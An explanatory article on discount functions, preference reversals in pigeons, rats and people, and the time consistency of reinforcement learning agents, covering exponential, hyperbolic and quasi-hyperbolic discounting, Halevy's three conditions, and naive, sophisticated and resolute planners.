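# Preference reversals and choices over time in trained reinforcement learning agents and language models

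## Discounting and why a choice can reverse

Intertemporal choice is choice between outcomes that arrive at different times, such as a small payment today or a larger one next month. Most people and animals value a reward less the longer they have to wait for it. Economists and psychologists call this discounting and describe it with a discount function, d(t), which gives the weight an agent puts now on a reward that arrives after a delay t. Some discount functions allow preference reversals, in which an agent can prefer the larger, later of two rewards while both are far off but the smaller, earlier one when both are near, even though the amounts and the time between them are the same.

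Psychologists first studied reversals in pigeons, rats and people. Researchers can now ask whether trained reinforcement learning agents and language models also reverse their choices. Designers choose d(t) only for the reinforcement learning agents.

### Learning from reward and learning from text

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent acts in an environment over a series of time steps. At each step the agent is in a state, which consists of everything about the situation that affects what happens next. The agent takes an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number called the reward. A policy is a rule that maps states to actions. The value of an action in a given state is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and then follows the policy, with each reward multiplied by d(t), where t is the number of steps until that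 reward arrives. The agent estimates these values from experience and shifts its policy towards actions with high estimated values.

*Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations* (Kurth-Nelson and Redish, 2009) gives two reasons for an agent to discount future rewards. The longer the wait, the more likely it is that something unexpected cancels the reward, and a reward that comes early can be used early. In the standard setup, described in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019), the designer picks a single number γ, at least 0 and below 1, and a reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its size and one 1,000 steps away for almost nothing, so γ also determines how far ahead the agent effectively looks. A constant γ is also convenient for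 learning because the value of a state is the next reward plus γ times the value of the next state, which lets the agent correct its estimates one step at a time.

A language model learns differently. It is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers first train it on a very large body of mostly human writing, adjusting it to give more probability to the token that actually came next. They then train it on examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning to make answers more likely when human raters or automatic graders score them highly. Neither stage includes a discount function for delayed payments. If the second stage uses a γ, it applies to steps of generated text, not to the time before a payment. Researchers therefore have to infer any time preference the model has from its answers to a designed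 set of choices, a method called elicitation.

### Three discount functions

Most of the literature uses one of three forms.

- Exponential discounting: d(t) = γ^t. Each extra step of delay costs the same proportion of value, however far away the reward is.
- Hyperbolic discounting: d(t) = 1/(1 + kt), with k above zero. An extra step costs a lot when the reward is near and very little when it is far. With k = 1 per day, the first day of waiting halves a reward's value, while moving the reward from day 365 to day 366 takes off less than 0.3%.
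- Quasi-hyperbolic (β-δ) discounting: d(0) = 1, and d(t) = βδ^t for every later period. An immediate reward keeps its full weight. Every future reward is multiplied by β once, and by δ for each period of delay. If β is below 1 the agent has a present bias, meaning extra weight on rewards available now beyond what a constant rate gives.

The value of k in the hyperbolic formula depends on the time unit. A k of 1 per day gives the same curve as 365 per year, and a reward loses half its value at a delay of 1/k. The unit matters when comparing species. *Delay discounting*, a review of the animal work by Vanderveldt, Oliveira and Green, lists as one proposed difference that nonhuman animals discount over seconds, far faster than people do.

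### One million now, or a little more tomorrow

Fedus and colleagues illustrate hyperbolic preferences with a stranger who offers $1M immediately or $1.1M tomorrow. Many people would take the $1M. If the stranger then changes the offer to $1M in 365 days or $1.1M in 366, many would wait the extra day. In the standard vocabulary, the $1M is the smaller-sooner option, the $1.1M is the larger-later option, and the 365 days added to both is a front-end delay.

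A hyperbolic chooser with k = 1 per day can have $1M in t days or $1.1M one day after that. The smaller-sooner sum is worth $1M/(1 + t) to the chooser now, and the larger-later sum is worth $1.1M/(2 + t).

| Days until the $1M | Present value of the $1M | Present value of the $1.1M, one day later | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000,000 | $550,000 | take the $1M |
| 1 | $500,000 | $366,667 | take the $1M |
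| 5 | $166,667 | $157,143 | take the $1M |
| 9 | $100,000 | $100,000 | indifferent |
| 30 | $32,258 | $34,375 | wait |
| 365 | $2,732 | $2,997 | wait |

The two values are equal when 1.1(1 + t) = 2 + t, which gives t = 9. The chooser takes the $1M if it is less than nine days away and waits if it is further away.

An exponential chooser compares $1M × γ^t with $1.1M × γ^(t+1). Dividing both by $1M × γ^t leaves 1 and 1.1γ, so the choice doesn't depend on the start date, t. The chooser waits in both offers if γ is above about 0.909 per day, and takes the $1M in both if γ is below that.

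The quasi-hyperbolic chooser also switches, but at a different point. Suppose β = 0.7 and δ = 0.99 per day. If the $1M is available today, the $1.1M a day later is worth 0.7 × 0.99 × $1.1M, about $762,000, so the chooser takes the $1M. If both sums have the same front-end delay, β multiplies both and cancels. The comparison is then 1 against 1.1δ, or 1.089, so the chooser waits for the larger sum. Cheung (2024), in *Time Preference*, an overview of how experimenters measure time preferences, likewise explains that a hyperbolic chooser can switch some time before the smaller reward comes due, while a quasi-hyperbolic chooser switches only when that reward is available immediately.

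The value k = 1 per day makes the arithmetic easy but is extremely steep. For general k, the point of indifference is at t = 10 − 1/k days, so there is no reversal unless k is above 0.1 per day. The human averages further down are several times below this threshold. A person with an ordinary k who followed the formula exactly would wait for the $1.1M in both offers, so if many people really do refuse to wait until tomorrow, the plain hyperbola doesn't explain their choice. Fedus and colleagues attribute it to distrust, because tomorrow's promise may be a lie, but a promise that has held for 365 days will probably hold for one more. They also note that people discount sums of different sizes at different rates, so the pattern might not appear for $1 against $1.10.

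Both offers are also made on the same day, so they don't show whether someone who chose to wait would change their mind as day 365 approached.

### Why only a constant rate is consistent

In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1956), the economist Robert Strotz asked whether a person who is free to reconsider a plan will stick to it if nothing unexpected happens. He proved that if the discount function depends only on the delay from the present, the person will in general stick to the plan only when that function is exponential.

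Today, the trade-off between a reward on day t and one on day t + 1 depends on the ratio d(t+1)/d(t). When day t arrives, the same trade-off depends on d(1)/d(0). The two judgements agree for all reward amounts and every t only if these ratios all equal one constant, γ. Since d(0) = 1, it follows that d(t) = γ^t. Strotz makes the same argument with calendar years. Under a constant discount rate, 1957 matters relative to 1958 exactly as much in 1956 as it does in 1957, so the person in 1957 still agrees with the plan made in 1956.

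The condition that d depends only on delay matters here. Strotz distinguishes weight that depends on delay from weight attached to a date. Someone may care specially about champagne on September 26 because it is their birthday, and that weight does not change as the day approaches. Date-based weights can vary in any way across the calendar without producing inconsistency.

An exponential chooser with a low γ is impatient but consistent: it always takes the early reward and never reverses a plan. Newall and Peacey (2026), in *It will be worth it, in the end*, argue that the same is true of people. A lasting preference for having things now fits the constant-rate model, they say, and the choices that do not fit are the ones people later regret. Even a very high measured discount rate therefore does not show that someone has a self-control problem. Cheung concludes that a study has to be designed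 so that reversals can show up.

### Hyperbolic curves in pigeons, rats and people

Strotz sketched a discount curve that falls steeply over short delays and then flattens. In *Specious Reward*, the psychiatrist George Ainslie (1975) treated this curve as a theory of impulsiveness, since it would explain why people's preferences change as time passes even when they have learned nothing new.

Ainslie and Herrnstein (1981), in *Preference reversal and delayed reinforcement*, then tested six hungry pigeons. A peck on a green key brought 2 seconds of access to food after a delay of D seconds. A peck on a white key brought 4 seconds of access after D + 4 seconds. The experimenters varied D between 0.01 and 12 seconds over 320 sessions and 11 months. With D at 0.01 seconds, all six birds preferred the smaller, earlier reward. As D grew, all six switched to the larger, later reward, at delays between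 0.01 and 8 seconds. When D returned to 0.01 seconds, four birds switched back, but two kept choosing the larger reward on every trial, so experience of waiting may have changed those two.

A reversal like this fits a hyperbola, but it does not pin down the curve. James Mazur's adjusting-delay procedure does better. The experimenter fixes the delay to one option and moves the delay to the other up or down until the animal picks each about half the time. Setting the two hyperbolic values equal and solving for the longer delay gives

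D_large = (A_large/A_small) × D_small + (A_large/A_small − 1)/k,

where A is the amount and D the delay. If one plots the longer delay against the shorter, the hyperbola predicts a straight line whose slope is the ratio of the amounts. Exponential discounting predicts a slope of 1 for any amounts. Mazur and Biondi (2009), in *Delay-amount tradeoffs in choices by pigeons and rats*, ran the test with one reinforcer against two, one against three, and two against three. In both species the slopes depended on the ratio, as the hyperbola predicts and the exponential rules out. The intercepts suggested that rewards lose their strength four or five times more slowly for rats than for pigeons.

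There is serious doubt about whether these experiments measure a preference about time. The review *Time Discounting and Time Preference in Animals* argues that animals may be trying to maximize food over the long run but failing to take full account of the wait after each reward, in which case the tasks greatly overstate how much they discount. In the pigeon experiment, for example, every trial lasted 60 seconds, so choosing the small reward never brought the next trial sooner. But a bird that overlooked the dark period after eating, and compared food per second of waiting, would compare 2/D with 4/(D + 4). Its choice would reverse at D = 4 seconds, where the two are equal, and this is inside the range where the birds switched. The bird would appear to discount along a hyperbola-like curve without caring about delay as such.

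Most evidence on the shape of people's discount curves comes from choices about money. Bickel, Odum and Madden (1999), in *Impulsivity and Cigarette Smoking*, compared current smokers, ex-smokers and people who had never smoked. The hyperbolic equation fitted better than the exponential in 74 of 89 comparisons. Whether people put extra weight on money available today is more contested than this result about curve fits.

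### The Kirby questionnaire

The tasks psychologists use with people grew out of the rat and pigeon experiments (Wang and Monterosso, 2025, *Framing as a mechanism to overcome the temptation of bad habits*). One of the most widely used is the 27-item Monetary Choice Questionnaire, often called the Kirby questionnaire after its first author, which researchers have since given to language models. In *Heroin addicts have higher discount rates for delayed rewards than non-drug-using controls*, Kirby, Petry and Bickel (1999) offered 56 heroin addicts and 60 controls of similar age choices between $11 to $80 immediately and $25 to $85 after a week to six months. Each participant had a one-in-six chance of receiving their choice from one randomly picked trial. The addicts' discount rates were on average twice those of the controls.

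Each item has a value of k at which a hyperbolic chooser would be indifferent between the two sums. The nine levels of k each appear three times, with small, medium and large rewards. The medium-reward items below come from the full list in PhenX Toolkit's *Delayed Reward Discounting (Monetary-Choice Questionnaire)*. The last column gives the constant daily loss of value, 1 − γ, at which an exponential chooser would be indifferent.

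| Item | k at indifference (per day) | Equivalent constant loss per day |
|---|---|---|
| $54 today or $55 in 117 days | 0.00016 | 0.016% |
| $47 today or $50 in 160 days | 0.00040 | 0.039% |
| $54 today or $60 in 111 days | 0.0010 | 0.095% |
| $49 today or $60 in 89 days | 0.0025 | 0.23% |
| $40 today or $55 in 62 days | 0.0060 | 0.51% |
| $34 today or $50 in 30 days | 0.016 | 1.3% |
| $27 today or $50 in 21 days | 0.041 | 2.9% |
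| $25 today or $60 in 14 days | 0.10 | 6.1% |
| $20 today or $55 in 7 days | 0.25 | 13% |

To estimate a respondent's k, the researcher sorts the items by k and finds where the respondent switches from taking the money today to waiting. Someone who takes the early sum up to the 0.0060 level and waits from 0.016 upwards gets the geometric mean of those two numbers, about 0.0098 per day. Someone who always waits gets 0.00016 and someone who never waits gets 0.25, so the questionnaire cannot measure a k outside that range. Respondents often switch more than once, and the researcher then picks the k that agrees with the most answers, as *Discounting of delayed rewards* (Yeh, Tegge and colleagues, 2023) describes. The share of answers that agree with that k is the consistency score. *Scoring the 27-Item Monetary Choice Questionnaire*, the guide to the scoring package beezdiscounting, treats a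 low score as a sign of a noisy or inattentive respondent.

*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) takes its human benchmarks from the original study, with a k of 0.013 per day for controls and 0.025 for heroin patients. At those rates, money loses half its value when it is delayed by about 77 days for controls and 40 days for patients.

A k from this questionnaire is easy to over-interpret because the scoring assumes hyperbolic discounting and does not test for it. The last column of the table rises in the same order as the middle one, and the same is true for the small and large rewards. A perfectly exponential chooser would therefore normally switch only once and get a high consistency score and a plausible k. The questionnaire also has no front-end delay, so it cannot detect present bias. As Cheung points out, a study that aims to detect present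 bias has to compare choices where the sooner reward is immediate with choices where it is not. *Does cross-modal discounting generalize to non-WEIRD cultures?* (2025), which used the questionnaire in the United States and Japan, notes that the sooner sum always comes today, so all 27 items are of the first kind.

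## Static reversals, dynamic reversals and changes of information

In a static reversal, a person prefers to take the stranger's $1M today, while also preferring to wait the extra day when both sums are a year off. In a dynamic reversal, the person chooses today to wait until day 366, but takes the $1M when day 365 comes.

Writers call both patterns "preference reversal". *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl, 2022) uses the term for the static pattern. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) describes the dynamic one, in which people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but 30 days later prefer $100 at once to $110 the next day. "Hyperbolic discounting" is ambiguous in the same way. *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 2005) points out that some authors use it to compare two different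 decision problems and others to compare one decision problem at two different times.

### Three conditions

Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, separates three conditions that preferences over dated rewards can meet or fail. Suppose a researcher asks someone for the smallest later sum they would accept in place of $100, where accepting it means waiting one extra week. The researcher asks three times:

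- In week 0, about $100 now or a larger sum in week 1. Call the answer A.
- In week 0, about $100 in week 4 or a larger sum in week 5. Call the answer B.
- In week 4, about $100 now or a larger sum in week 5. Call the answer C.

A higher answer means more impatience. The conditions are then:

- Stationarity: at any one moment, moving both rewards equally far into the future leaves their ranking unchanged.
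- Time invariance: two rewards at given delays from now have the same ranking, whatever the date on which the person judges them.
- Time consistency: two rewards on given dates have the same ranking, whatever the date on which the person judges them.

| Condition | Answers that must match | When the researcher asks | Sign of present bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationarity | A = B | both in week 0 | A above B |
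| Time invariance | A = C | week 0 and week 4 | none |
| Time consistency | B = C | week 0 and week 4 | C above B |

If any two of these equations hold, so does the third, as Halevy proves for all dates and amounts. If someone ranks two dated rewards today, time invariance implies that they will rank them the same way on a later day, provided both rewards are postponed by as much as the judgement is. By stationarity, the ranking made on that later day stays the same when both rewards are moved back to their original dates. The person therefore ranks the original rewards the same way on both days, which is time consistency. The other two cases work similarly.

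In a static reversal, A and B differ, so C can't equal both. But C can still equal B, in which case the person sticks to their plan. A static reversal therefore proves time inconsistency only if we also assume time invariance, which Halevy notes most of the literature does implicitly. Strotz also needed this assumption for his proof, which used a discount function that depends only on the delay from the present.

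Stationarity may not be desirable. *Time consistency and stationarity* gives an example about having wine on day 10, in which a person's preferences violate stationarity even though the person never disagrees with their future self about that day. According to the essay, time consistency has some intuitive appeal and stationarity has none.

### Asking the same people twice

Halevy put the three questions to first-year economics students at the University of British Columbia. The students had to attend weekly tutorials anyway, so collecting a later payment cost them no extra trip. For each question they chose between $100 and a series of later sums from $99 to $110, in steps of $1. (They also answered a $10 version, with similar results.)

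In the main experiment, the students knew from the start that they would choose again in week 4 and that a coin toss would decide which choice counted. A student might therefore repeat the first answer just to avoid a gamble between two different ones, and would then look consistent. So in a second experiment, Halevy did not tell students that they would face the choice again, moved the second session to week 5, and paid only on the later answers.

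| Pattern of answers, $100 questions | Main experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| All three equal | 41 | 22 |
| Only A = B (stationary) | 25 | 12 |
| Only A = C (time invariant) | 12 | 6 |
| Only B = C (time consistent) | 15 | 3 |
| No two equal | 24 | 16 |
| Total | 117 | 59 |

In the main experiment, 22 students showed static present bias in week 0, but eight of them gave exactly the answer in week 4 that they had planned. Of the 37 students who showed dynamic present bias, 18 had given two equal answers in week 0, so the static questions missed them. The static questions predicted time inconsistency better in the second experiment, where 22 of the 25 students who failed stationarity were time inconsistent, compared with 12 of the 34 who passed. A static reversal is therefore some evidence of time inconsistency, but the strength of that evidence seems to vary a lot even between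 two similar experiments.

Some of these differences are probably noise, since even a $1 gap between two answers counts as a failure. When Halevy ignored gaps of $1, the share of time-consistent students in the main experiment rose from 48% to 60%. Noise also makes people change their minds in both directions, whereas hyperbolic discounting predicts that they will mostly become more impatient. Of the 61 inconsistent students, 61% became more impatient, which is not significantly different from half.

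*Does temporal discounting explain unhealthy behavior?* (Story, Vlaev and colleagues, 2014) reviews other experiments that asked people twice, and their results are mixed. In an early study, Ainslie and Haendel asked people on a Monday to choose between a smaller sum on Friday and a larger one the following Monday, and asked again on the Friday. The most common pattern was to plan to wait and then take the smaller sum. But the money was hypothetical on the Monday and real on the Friday, so the delay wasn't the only thing that changed. Sayman and Öncüler used a similar design and found the opposite. In *Four days later in Cincinnati*, Read, Frederick and Airoldi (2012) found that shifts towards the smaller-sooner reward were as likely as shifts towards the larger-later one, although their participants had discounted hyperbolically in the usual questions asked at one time.

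Even a consistent shift towards impatience needn't come from the discount function. In Halevy's main experiment, 25 students took every immediate payment in at least one of the two lists that included immediate payments, and 18 of them were among the 37 with dynamic present bias. Halevy suggests that they were short of cash. Story and colleagues cite a study in which women asked about a month before labour preferred to avoid spinal anaesthesia, but often changed their minds during labour. The pain had made relief more valuable, and the women had not predicted by how much. This is why the definition of a dynamic reversal requires that nothing else has changed. That requirement is hard to meet with people, but it should be much easier to meet with a trained agent, because its designer can hold the rewards and the agent's state fixed.

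### Counting from now or from a fixed date

Lattimore and Hutter work out which discount functions keep a reinforcement learning agent to its plans. They let the weight on a reward depend on two dates, the date of judgement and the date of the reward. Write d_n(t) for the weight that an agent at step n puts on a reward arriving at step t, where t is now a date on the clock and not a delay. Their theorem is that the agent is time consistent in every environment if and only if, for each n, there is a positive number c_n such that

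d_n(t) = c_n × d_0(t) for every t from n onwards.

Multiplying every weight by the same positive number leaves the ranking of plans unchanged. Conversely, if the ratio between the weights on two dates changes between step 0 and step n, we can pick two reward sizes, one for each date, whose ratio falls between the old and new values, and the agent will reverse its choice between them.

Most discounting models measure delay from the current time n, so that d_n(t) = d(t − n). Lattimore and Hutter call this sliding discounting, and in this case their condition gives Strotz's result that only exponential discounting is consistent. An agent can instead measure delay from a fixed start and use the same weights d_0(t) throughout its life. Then c_n is always 1, and any discount curve is consistent, including a hyperbola.

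Suppose two agents with k = 1 per day can each choose between $1M on day 365 and $1.1M on day 366. On day 0, both plan to wait for the larger sum. On day 365, the sliding agent gives the two sums weights of 1 and 1/2, and takes the $1M. The fixed-start agent still gives them weights of 1/366 and 1/367, and waits. A researcher can't tell the agents apart by questioning them on day 0, because their weights on that day are identical. The fixed-start agent violates time invariance because a one-day wait starting now reduces a reward's value to it by half on day 0 and by almost nothing on day 365.

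Sliding discount curves other than hyperbolas can also cause preference reversals. Lattimore and Hutter describe an environment in which the agent can collect a single reward at any step, and the reward grows the longer the agent waits, from 1/2 to 2/3 to 3/4 and so on. An agent that values the current step and the next one equally, and ignores all later steps, plans at the first step to collect 2/3 at the second. At the second step it can get 3/4 by waiting one more step, so it waits. It keeps postponing and never collects anything. An exponential agent with γ = 0.9 values the first four options at 0.5, 0.6, 0.608 and 0.583, so it plans to collect at the third step and does so.

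An agent that gives equal weight to every reward before some fixed step m is also consistent, because its horizon does not move. Game-playing programs that search a fixed number of moves ahead can be inconsistent, because their horizon moves forward with each turn. Lattimore and Hutter think serious inconsistency is rare in practice, presumably because few games reward postponement in this way.

### A risk of unknown size

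An agent can arrive at a hyperbolic discount function measured from a fixed starting point by reasoning about risk. Peter Sozou published the argument in 1998, and Story, Moutoussis and Dolan (2016) set out the mathematics in *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders*.

Suppose the agent has no time preference as such and discounts only because a promised reward may disappear. The hazard rate λ is the chance per unit of time that the reward disappears, given that it is still there. If λ is constant and the agent knows it, the reward survives to time t with probability e^(−λt), so the agent discounts exponentially.

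Now suppose λ is constant but unknown. Let the agent's prior belief about it be the exponential distribution with density (1/k)e^(−λ/k), which has mean k. The probability that the reward survives to time t is the average of e^(−λt) over this belief:

S(t) = ∫₀^∞ (1/k) e^(−λ/k) e^(−λt) dλ = (1/k) / (1/k + t) = 1/(1 + kt).

This is exactly the hyperbolic discount function, and k is now the hazard rate the agent expects at the start. The curve flattens because a reward that has survived for a long time probably has a low λ, and so is likely to survive a little longer.

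On day 0, this agent makes the same choices as a hyperbolic chooser with the same k, including static reversals. With k = 1 per day, it plans to wait for the $1.1M on day 366.

What happens on day 365, if the offer still stands? The agent has learned something in the meantime, because a high λ would probably have wiped out the offer long ago. By Bayes' rule, its belief after n days of survival is proportional to

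e^(−λ/k) × e^(−λn) = e^(−λ(1/k + n)).

This is again an exponential distribution, with a mean of k/(1 + kn). So the agent still discounts hyperbolically, but its k has fallen to k/(1 + kn). After 365 days, a k of 1 per day has fallen to 1/366, or about 0.0027 per day.

Once the offer has survived to day n, the probability that it survives to a later day t is S(t)/S(n). The agent therefore divides the value of every option by the same number, S(n), so the ranking can't change and the agent keeps to its plan. In Lattimore and Hutter's terms, c_n = 1/S(n), which meets their condition.

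The table follows the choice between $1M on day 365 and $1.1M on day 366. The last two columns give the value of the larger sum divided by the value of the smaller one, so the agent waits if the number is above 1.

| Day of judgement | k after updating (per day) | Ratio, agent that updates | Ratio, agent that keeps k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.097 | 1.097 |
| 300 | 0.0033 | 1.097 | 1.084 |
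| 356 | 0.0028 | 1.097 | 1.000 |
| 365 | 0.0027 | 1.097 | 0.550 |

The agent that keeps k = 1 reverses its preference nine days before the $1M comes due, while the agent that updates never does. Uncertainty about a constant risk therefore explains static reversals but gives no reason to expect dynamic ones. Fedus and colleagues make the same argument in words when they use distrust to explain the choices in the two offers. By that argument, a chooser who takes the $1M today out of distrust should still keep a plan to wait a year.

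Halevy (2005) proves a more general version in *Diminishing Impatience*. Whatever the pattern of risk over time, an agent that updates by Bayes' rule is time consistent if and only if its pure time preference, the part of its discounting that would remain without any risk, is exponential. A time-consistent agent is less impatient about distant waits than about near ones exactly when the hazard rate it expects is falling. Distrust might also explain the choices of some of the 15 students in the later experiment who were time consistent but not stationary. Eight of them were less patient about money available now, as they would be if they distrusted the experimenter. The other seven were more patient about money available now, and Halevy suggests that such students expected to miss more tutorials towards the end of term.

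Uncertainty about the discount rate has a different effect from uncertainty about the hazard rate. If the agent is unsure of its own discount rate and averages over several possible rates, the average curve also flattens with delay, but Halevy notes that this leads to inconsistent choices. The likely reason is that a reward's survival is evidence about the hazard rate but not about how patient the agent should be, so the agent applies the same average afresh each day.

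Dasgupta and Maskin claim that Sozou's model predicts "just the opposite" of a dynamic reversal. In their example, someone decides in February to do a seven-hour tax return on April 1 instead of an eight-hour one on April 15. As April approaches and the task has not disappeared, the expected hazard falls, so they argue that the person should become even more determined not to postpone. But the person already allowed for this fall when comparing the two dates in February, so the ratio between the two options stays the same and the preference does not shift in either direction. Dasgupta and Maskin reach the same conclusion for a hazard rate that falls in a known way, and Sozou's model is a case of that once we average over λ.

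A reinforcement learning agent with hyperbolic discounting is consistent over time only if its k falls as it waits. The agent designed by Schultheis and colleagues does this updating by weighting a reward at time τ by S(τ)/S(t), where t is the current time. Its best action then depends on the time as well as the state, so it doesn't have a stationary policy. (A stationary policy is a rule for acting that doesn't depend on the time, whereas Halevy's stationarity is a condition on preferences at one moment.) If a designer uses the hazard argument to justify a hyperbola but keeps k fixed and measures delays from each new present, the agent lacks the updating that would make its choices consistent.

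### Rewards that may come early

Survival doesn't change the agent's ranking because it improves the prospects of both options equally. Other information can favour one of them. Dasgupta and Maskin, for example, consider an agent that is unsure when a reward will arrive.

Their example is a blackbird that can watch either a raspberry bush or a blackberry bush. The blackberries are the bigger meal but will probably ripen later. Either bush may ripen early, and crows may strip the fruit at any time. Suppose the raspberries are worth 1 and due on day 5, and the blackberries are worth 1.4 and due on day 10. Each bush has a 5% chance of ripening on each day before its due date, and the crows come at a constant rate of 0.1 per day. At the start, the blackberries have an expected value of 0.70 and the raspberries 0.65, so the bird watches the blackberries. If neither bush has ripened by day 4, the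 values are 0.88 and 0.91, and the bird prefers the raspberries. Its preference switches at about day 2.8.

Each day without ripe fruit has two effects. It brings both due dates nearer, which raises the value of each option in proportion to its current value. It also uses up some of the chance of an early meal, which lowers the value of the blackberries more because they are the bigger meal. When the two options are equally valuable, the first effect is the same for both, so the second makes the bird prefer the raspberries. Dasgupta and Maskin prove that the preference can switch only once, and only from the blackberries to the raspberries. The proof needs some assumptions about the chances of early arrival. For example, if only the raspberries could ripen early during some period, waiting through it without fruit would instead lower their value relative to the blackberries.

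The bird starts by waiting for the larger-later reward and switches to the smaller-sooner one as the smaller one gets close, because it has learned that nothing has ripened. Switching is the best response to that information, although from outside it looks just like a dynamic reversal. A bird that could plan ahead would include the switch in its plan and would give up nothing to prevent it. This suggests testing for real inconsistency by checking whether the agent, at the start, would give something up to remove its own later choice.

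Some pigeons act to prevent their own preference reversals. In experiments by Rachlin and Green and by Ainslie, pigeons could choose a larger-later reward and then switch to a smaller-sooner one. They could also peck a key that removed the chance to switch. Few pigeons used this key at first, and most of those that came to use it regularly had often switched to the smaller reward.

Dasgupta and Maskin propose that evolution gave birds an urge to switch that helps in the usual case, where food may come early. In the laboratory, food never comes early, but a bird can't observe this directly, so it switches when it shouldn't and learns only slowly to block the urge. The account fits the findings, but it was built to explain them. If it is right, a trained agent could have the same problem, because a policy that switches for good reason in its training environment would be inconsistent in a test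 environment where rewards always arrive exactly on time.

### Giving in to a cue

An agent can also reverse its choice without hyperbolic discounting and without learning anything new about the rewards. Story and colleagues show this with a model of a dieter who comes across a biscuit tin.

Their model combines two reinforcement learning methods for valuing an action. A model-based system predicts the states that would follow each action and adds up the discounted rewards. A model-free system stores a single number for each action in each state, learned from past rewards, and doesn't represent what comes next. Both discount exponentially with the same γ.

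The biscuit gives a reward R_c after a short delay c. Abstaining gives a health reward R_h after a longer delay, c + h. The model-free system has learned the value of eating biscuits when the tin is there. It has never experienced the health benefit, so its stored value for abstaining is zero. Suppose that in advance, away from the tin, the person is exactly indifferent:

R_h × γ^(c+h) = R_c × γ^c.

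Once the tin is in front of the person, the stored values affect the choice. The person's overall valuation gives weight ω to the model-based system and 1 − ω to the model-free one. Both systems value the biscuit at R_c × γ^c, so the weighted average is the same. Only the model-based system values abstaining, so that option is now worth ω × R_h × γ^(c+h). If ω is below 1, the person eats the biscuit.

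The model also covers people who were not indifferent beforehand. Someone holds out only if they valued abstaining beforehand at more than 1/ω times the biscuit. With ω = 0.7 this is about 1.43 times, so a person who valued abstaining at 1.2 times the biscuit would sincerely plan to abstain and then give in.

This is a failure of time consistency, because the planner had the information about the biscuits from the start and the rewards haven't changed. It happened because the planner left out the effect of the stored values. So an agent can show a dynamic reversal without discounting hyperbolically, and a static reversal doesn't show that it will abandon its plans.

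To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would have to vary the cue and the delay independently. This is hard in ordinary life because seeing a biscuit tin usually also means that a biscuit is seconds away. For this reason, Story and colleagues accept that hyperbolic discounting could explain some cue-triggered choices. If the choice depends on the delay, the person should give in at the same point whether or not they can see the tin. If it depends on the stored value, they should give in when the tin appears, even if it stays locked for another hour, provided that they have learned to value reaching for it in that situation.

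## Naive, sophisticated and resolute agents

A discount function describes how an agent ranks sequences of rewards at each moment. If the function isn't exponential, the rankings at different moments can conflict, and the function doesn't determine which of them the agent acts on. For example, the sliding hyperbolic agent wants on day 0 to wait for the $1.1M, but on day 365 it wants the $1M. Whether it would commit on day 0 to waiting, if it could, depends on what it expects to do on day 365, which d(t) doesn't specify.

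Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, define three ways of acting on the same discount function. They mostly consider episodic environments, which here means that every run ends within some fixed number of steps. Let h be the history so far and |h| its length in steps. The value of following policy π from h onwards, with the discounting shifted by n steps, is

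V_n(π, h) = E[Σ d(t + n) × r_t],

where r_t is the reward t steps after h. With n = 0 the agent judges from the present, and with n = |h| it judges from the start of the run. The three kinds of policy are then:

- Resolute: after every history h, no other policy has a higher V_n with n = |h|.
- Naive: after every history h, any action the policy might take is one that some policy with the highest possible V_0 would take.
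- Sophisticated: after every history h, any action the policy might take has the highest value judged from the present, given that this same policy will choose all the later actions.

A resolute agent makes the same choices as the agent in the previous section that measures every delay from a fixed start. A naive agent makes the best plan from its current standpoint, takes the first step, and then plans again from scratch. A sophisticated agent treats its own later choices as facts about the world and does the best it can given them.

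### The gym membership

Skalse and Abate illustrate the definitions with an agent that can buy a gym membership or go home. Buying gives a reward of −1. At the next step, the agent can exercise, for a reward of −16, or go home, for a reward of 0. If it exercises, it receives a reward of 30 one step later from the benefits. The discount function is d(t) = 1/(1 + t), with t in steps.

At the start, the plan to buy the membership and exercise is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, and going home is worth 0, so the plan to buy and exercise is best. Once the agent has the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, and going home is still worth 0.

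| Agent | What it does | Rewards it collects | Value judged from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolute | buys, exercises, enjoys the benefits | −1, −16, 30 | 1 |
| Naive | buys, then goes home | −1, 0 | −1 |
| Sophisticated | goes home without buying | 0 | 0 |

The naive agent does worst, because it gives up reward for a plan that it won't carry out. It is also the only agent that shows a dynamic reversal. The sophisticated agent has the same discount function but never forms a plan that it would later abandon, so the absence of dynamic reversals is weak evidence that an agent discounts exponentially.

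Offering the agent a way to commit itself has the opposite weakness, since this test can detect sophisticated agents but miss naive ones. Suppose the agent could pay, at the start, for a contract that forces it to exercise. The sophisticated agent would pay up to 1, while the naive agent would pay nothing because it already expects to exercise.

If there is nothing to decide beforehand, the two are indistinguishable. On day 365, naive and sophisticated agents both take the $1M.

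Skalse and Abate prove that under exponential discounting, all three definitions give the same policies, which are the ordinary optimal ones. In the gym example, an exponential agent that already has a membership exercises if −16 + 30γ is positive, which requires γ above about 0.53. At the start, it buys a membership if −1 − 16γ + 30γ² is positive, which requires γ above about 0.59. Between these values, it would use a membership it already had but would not buy one. Because the threshold for buying is higher, no value of γ makes the agent buy a membership and then go home.

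Naive planning also does little harm if the discount weights barely change from one step to the next. Lattimore and Hutter prove that the loss, judged from the start, is at most roughly the sum of these changes over the period that matters. Rounding errors in an exponential discount function, for example, can't cause a large loss.

Unlike naive and sophisticated agents, resolute agents need to track how much time has passed. In another of Skalse and Abate's examples, an agent chooses between a reward of 2 now and a reward of 3 one step later, again with d(t) = 1/(1 + t). Some runs begin at this choice, so a resolute agent compares 2 with 3/2 and takes the 2. Others begin two steps earlier, so it compares 2/3 with 3/4 and waits for the 3. The state at the choice is the same either way, so no stationary policy is resolute here. Naive and sophisticated agents always discount from the present,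 and every episodic environment has a stationary policy of each kind. This matters for the trained agents discussed later, because many of them see only the current state.

### Routes past the donut store

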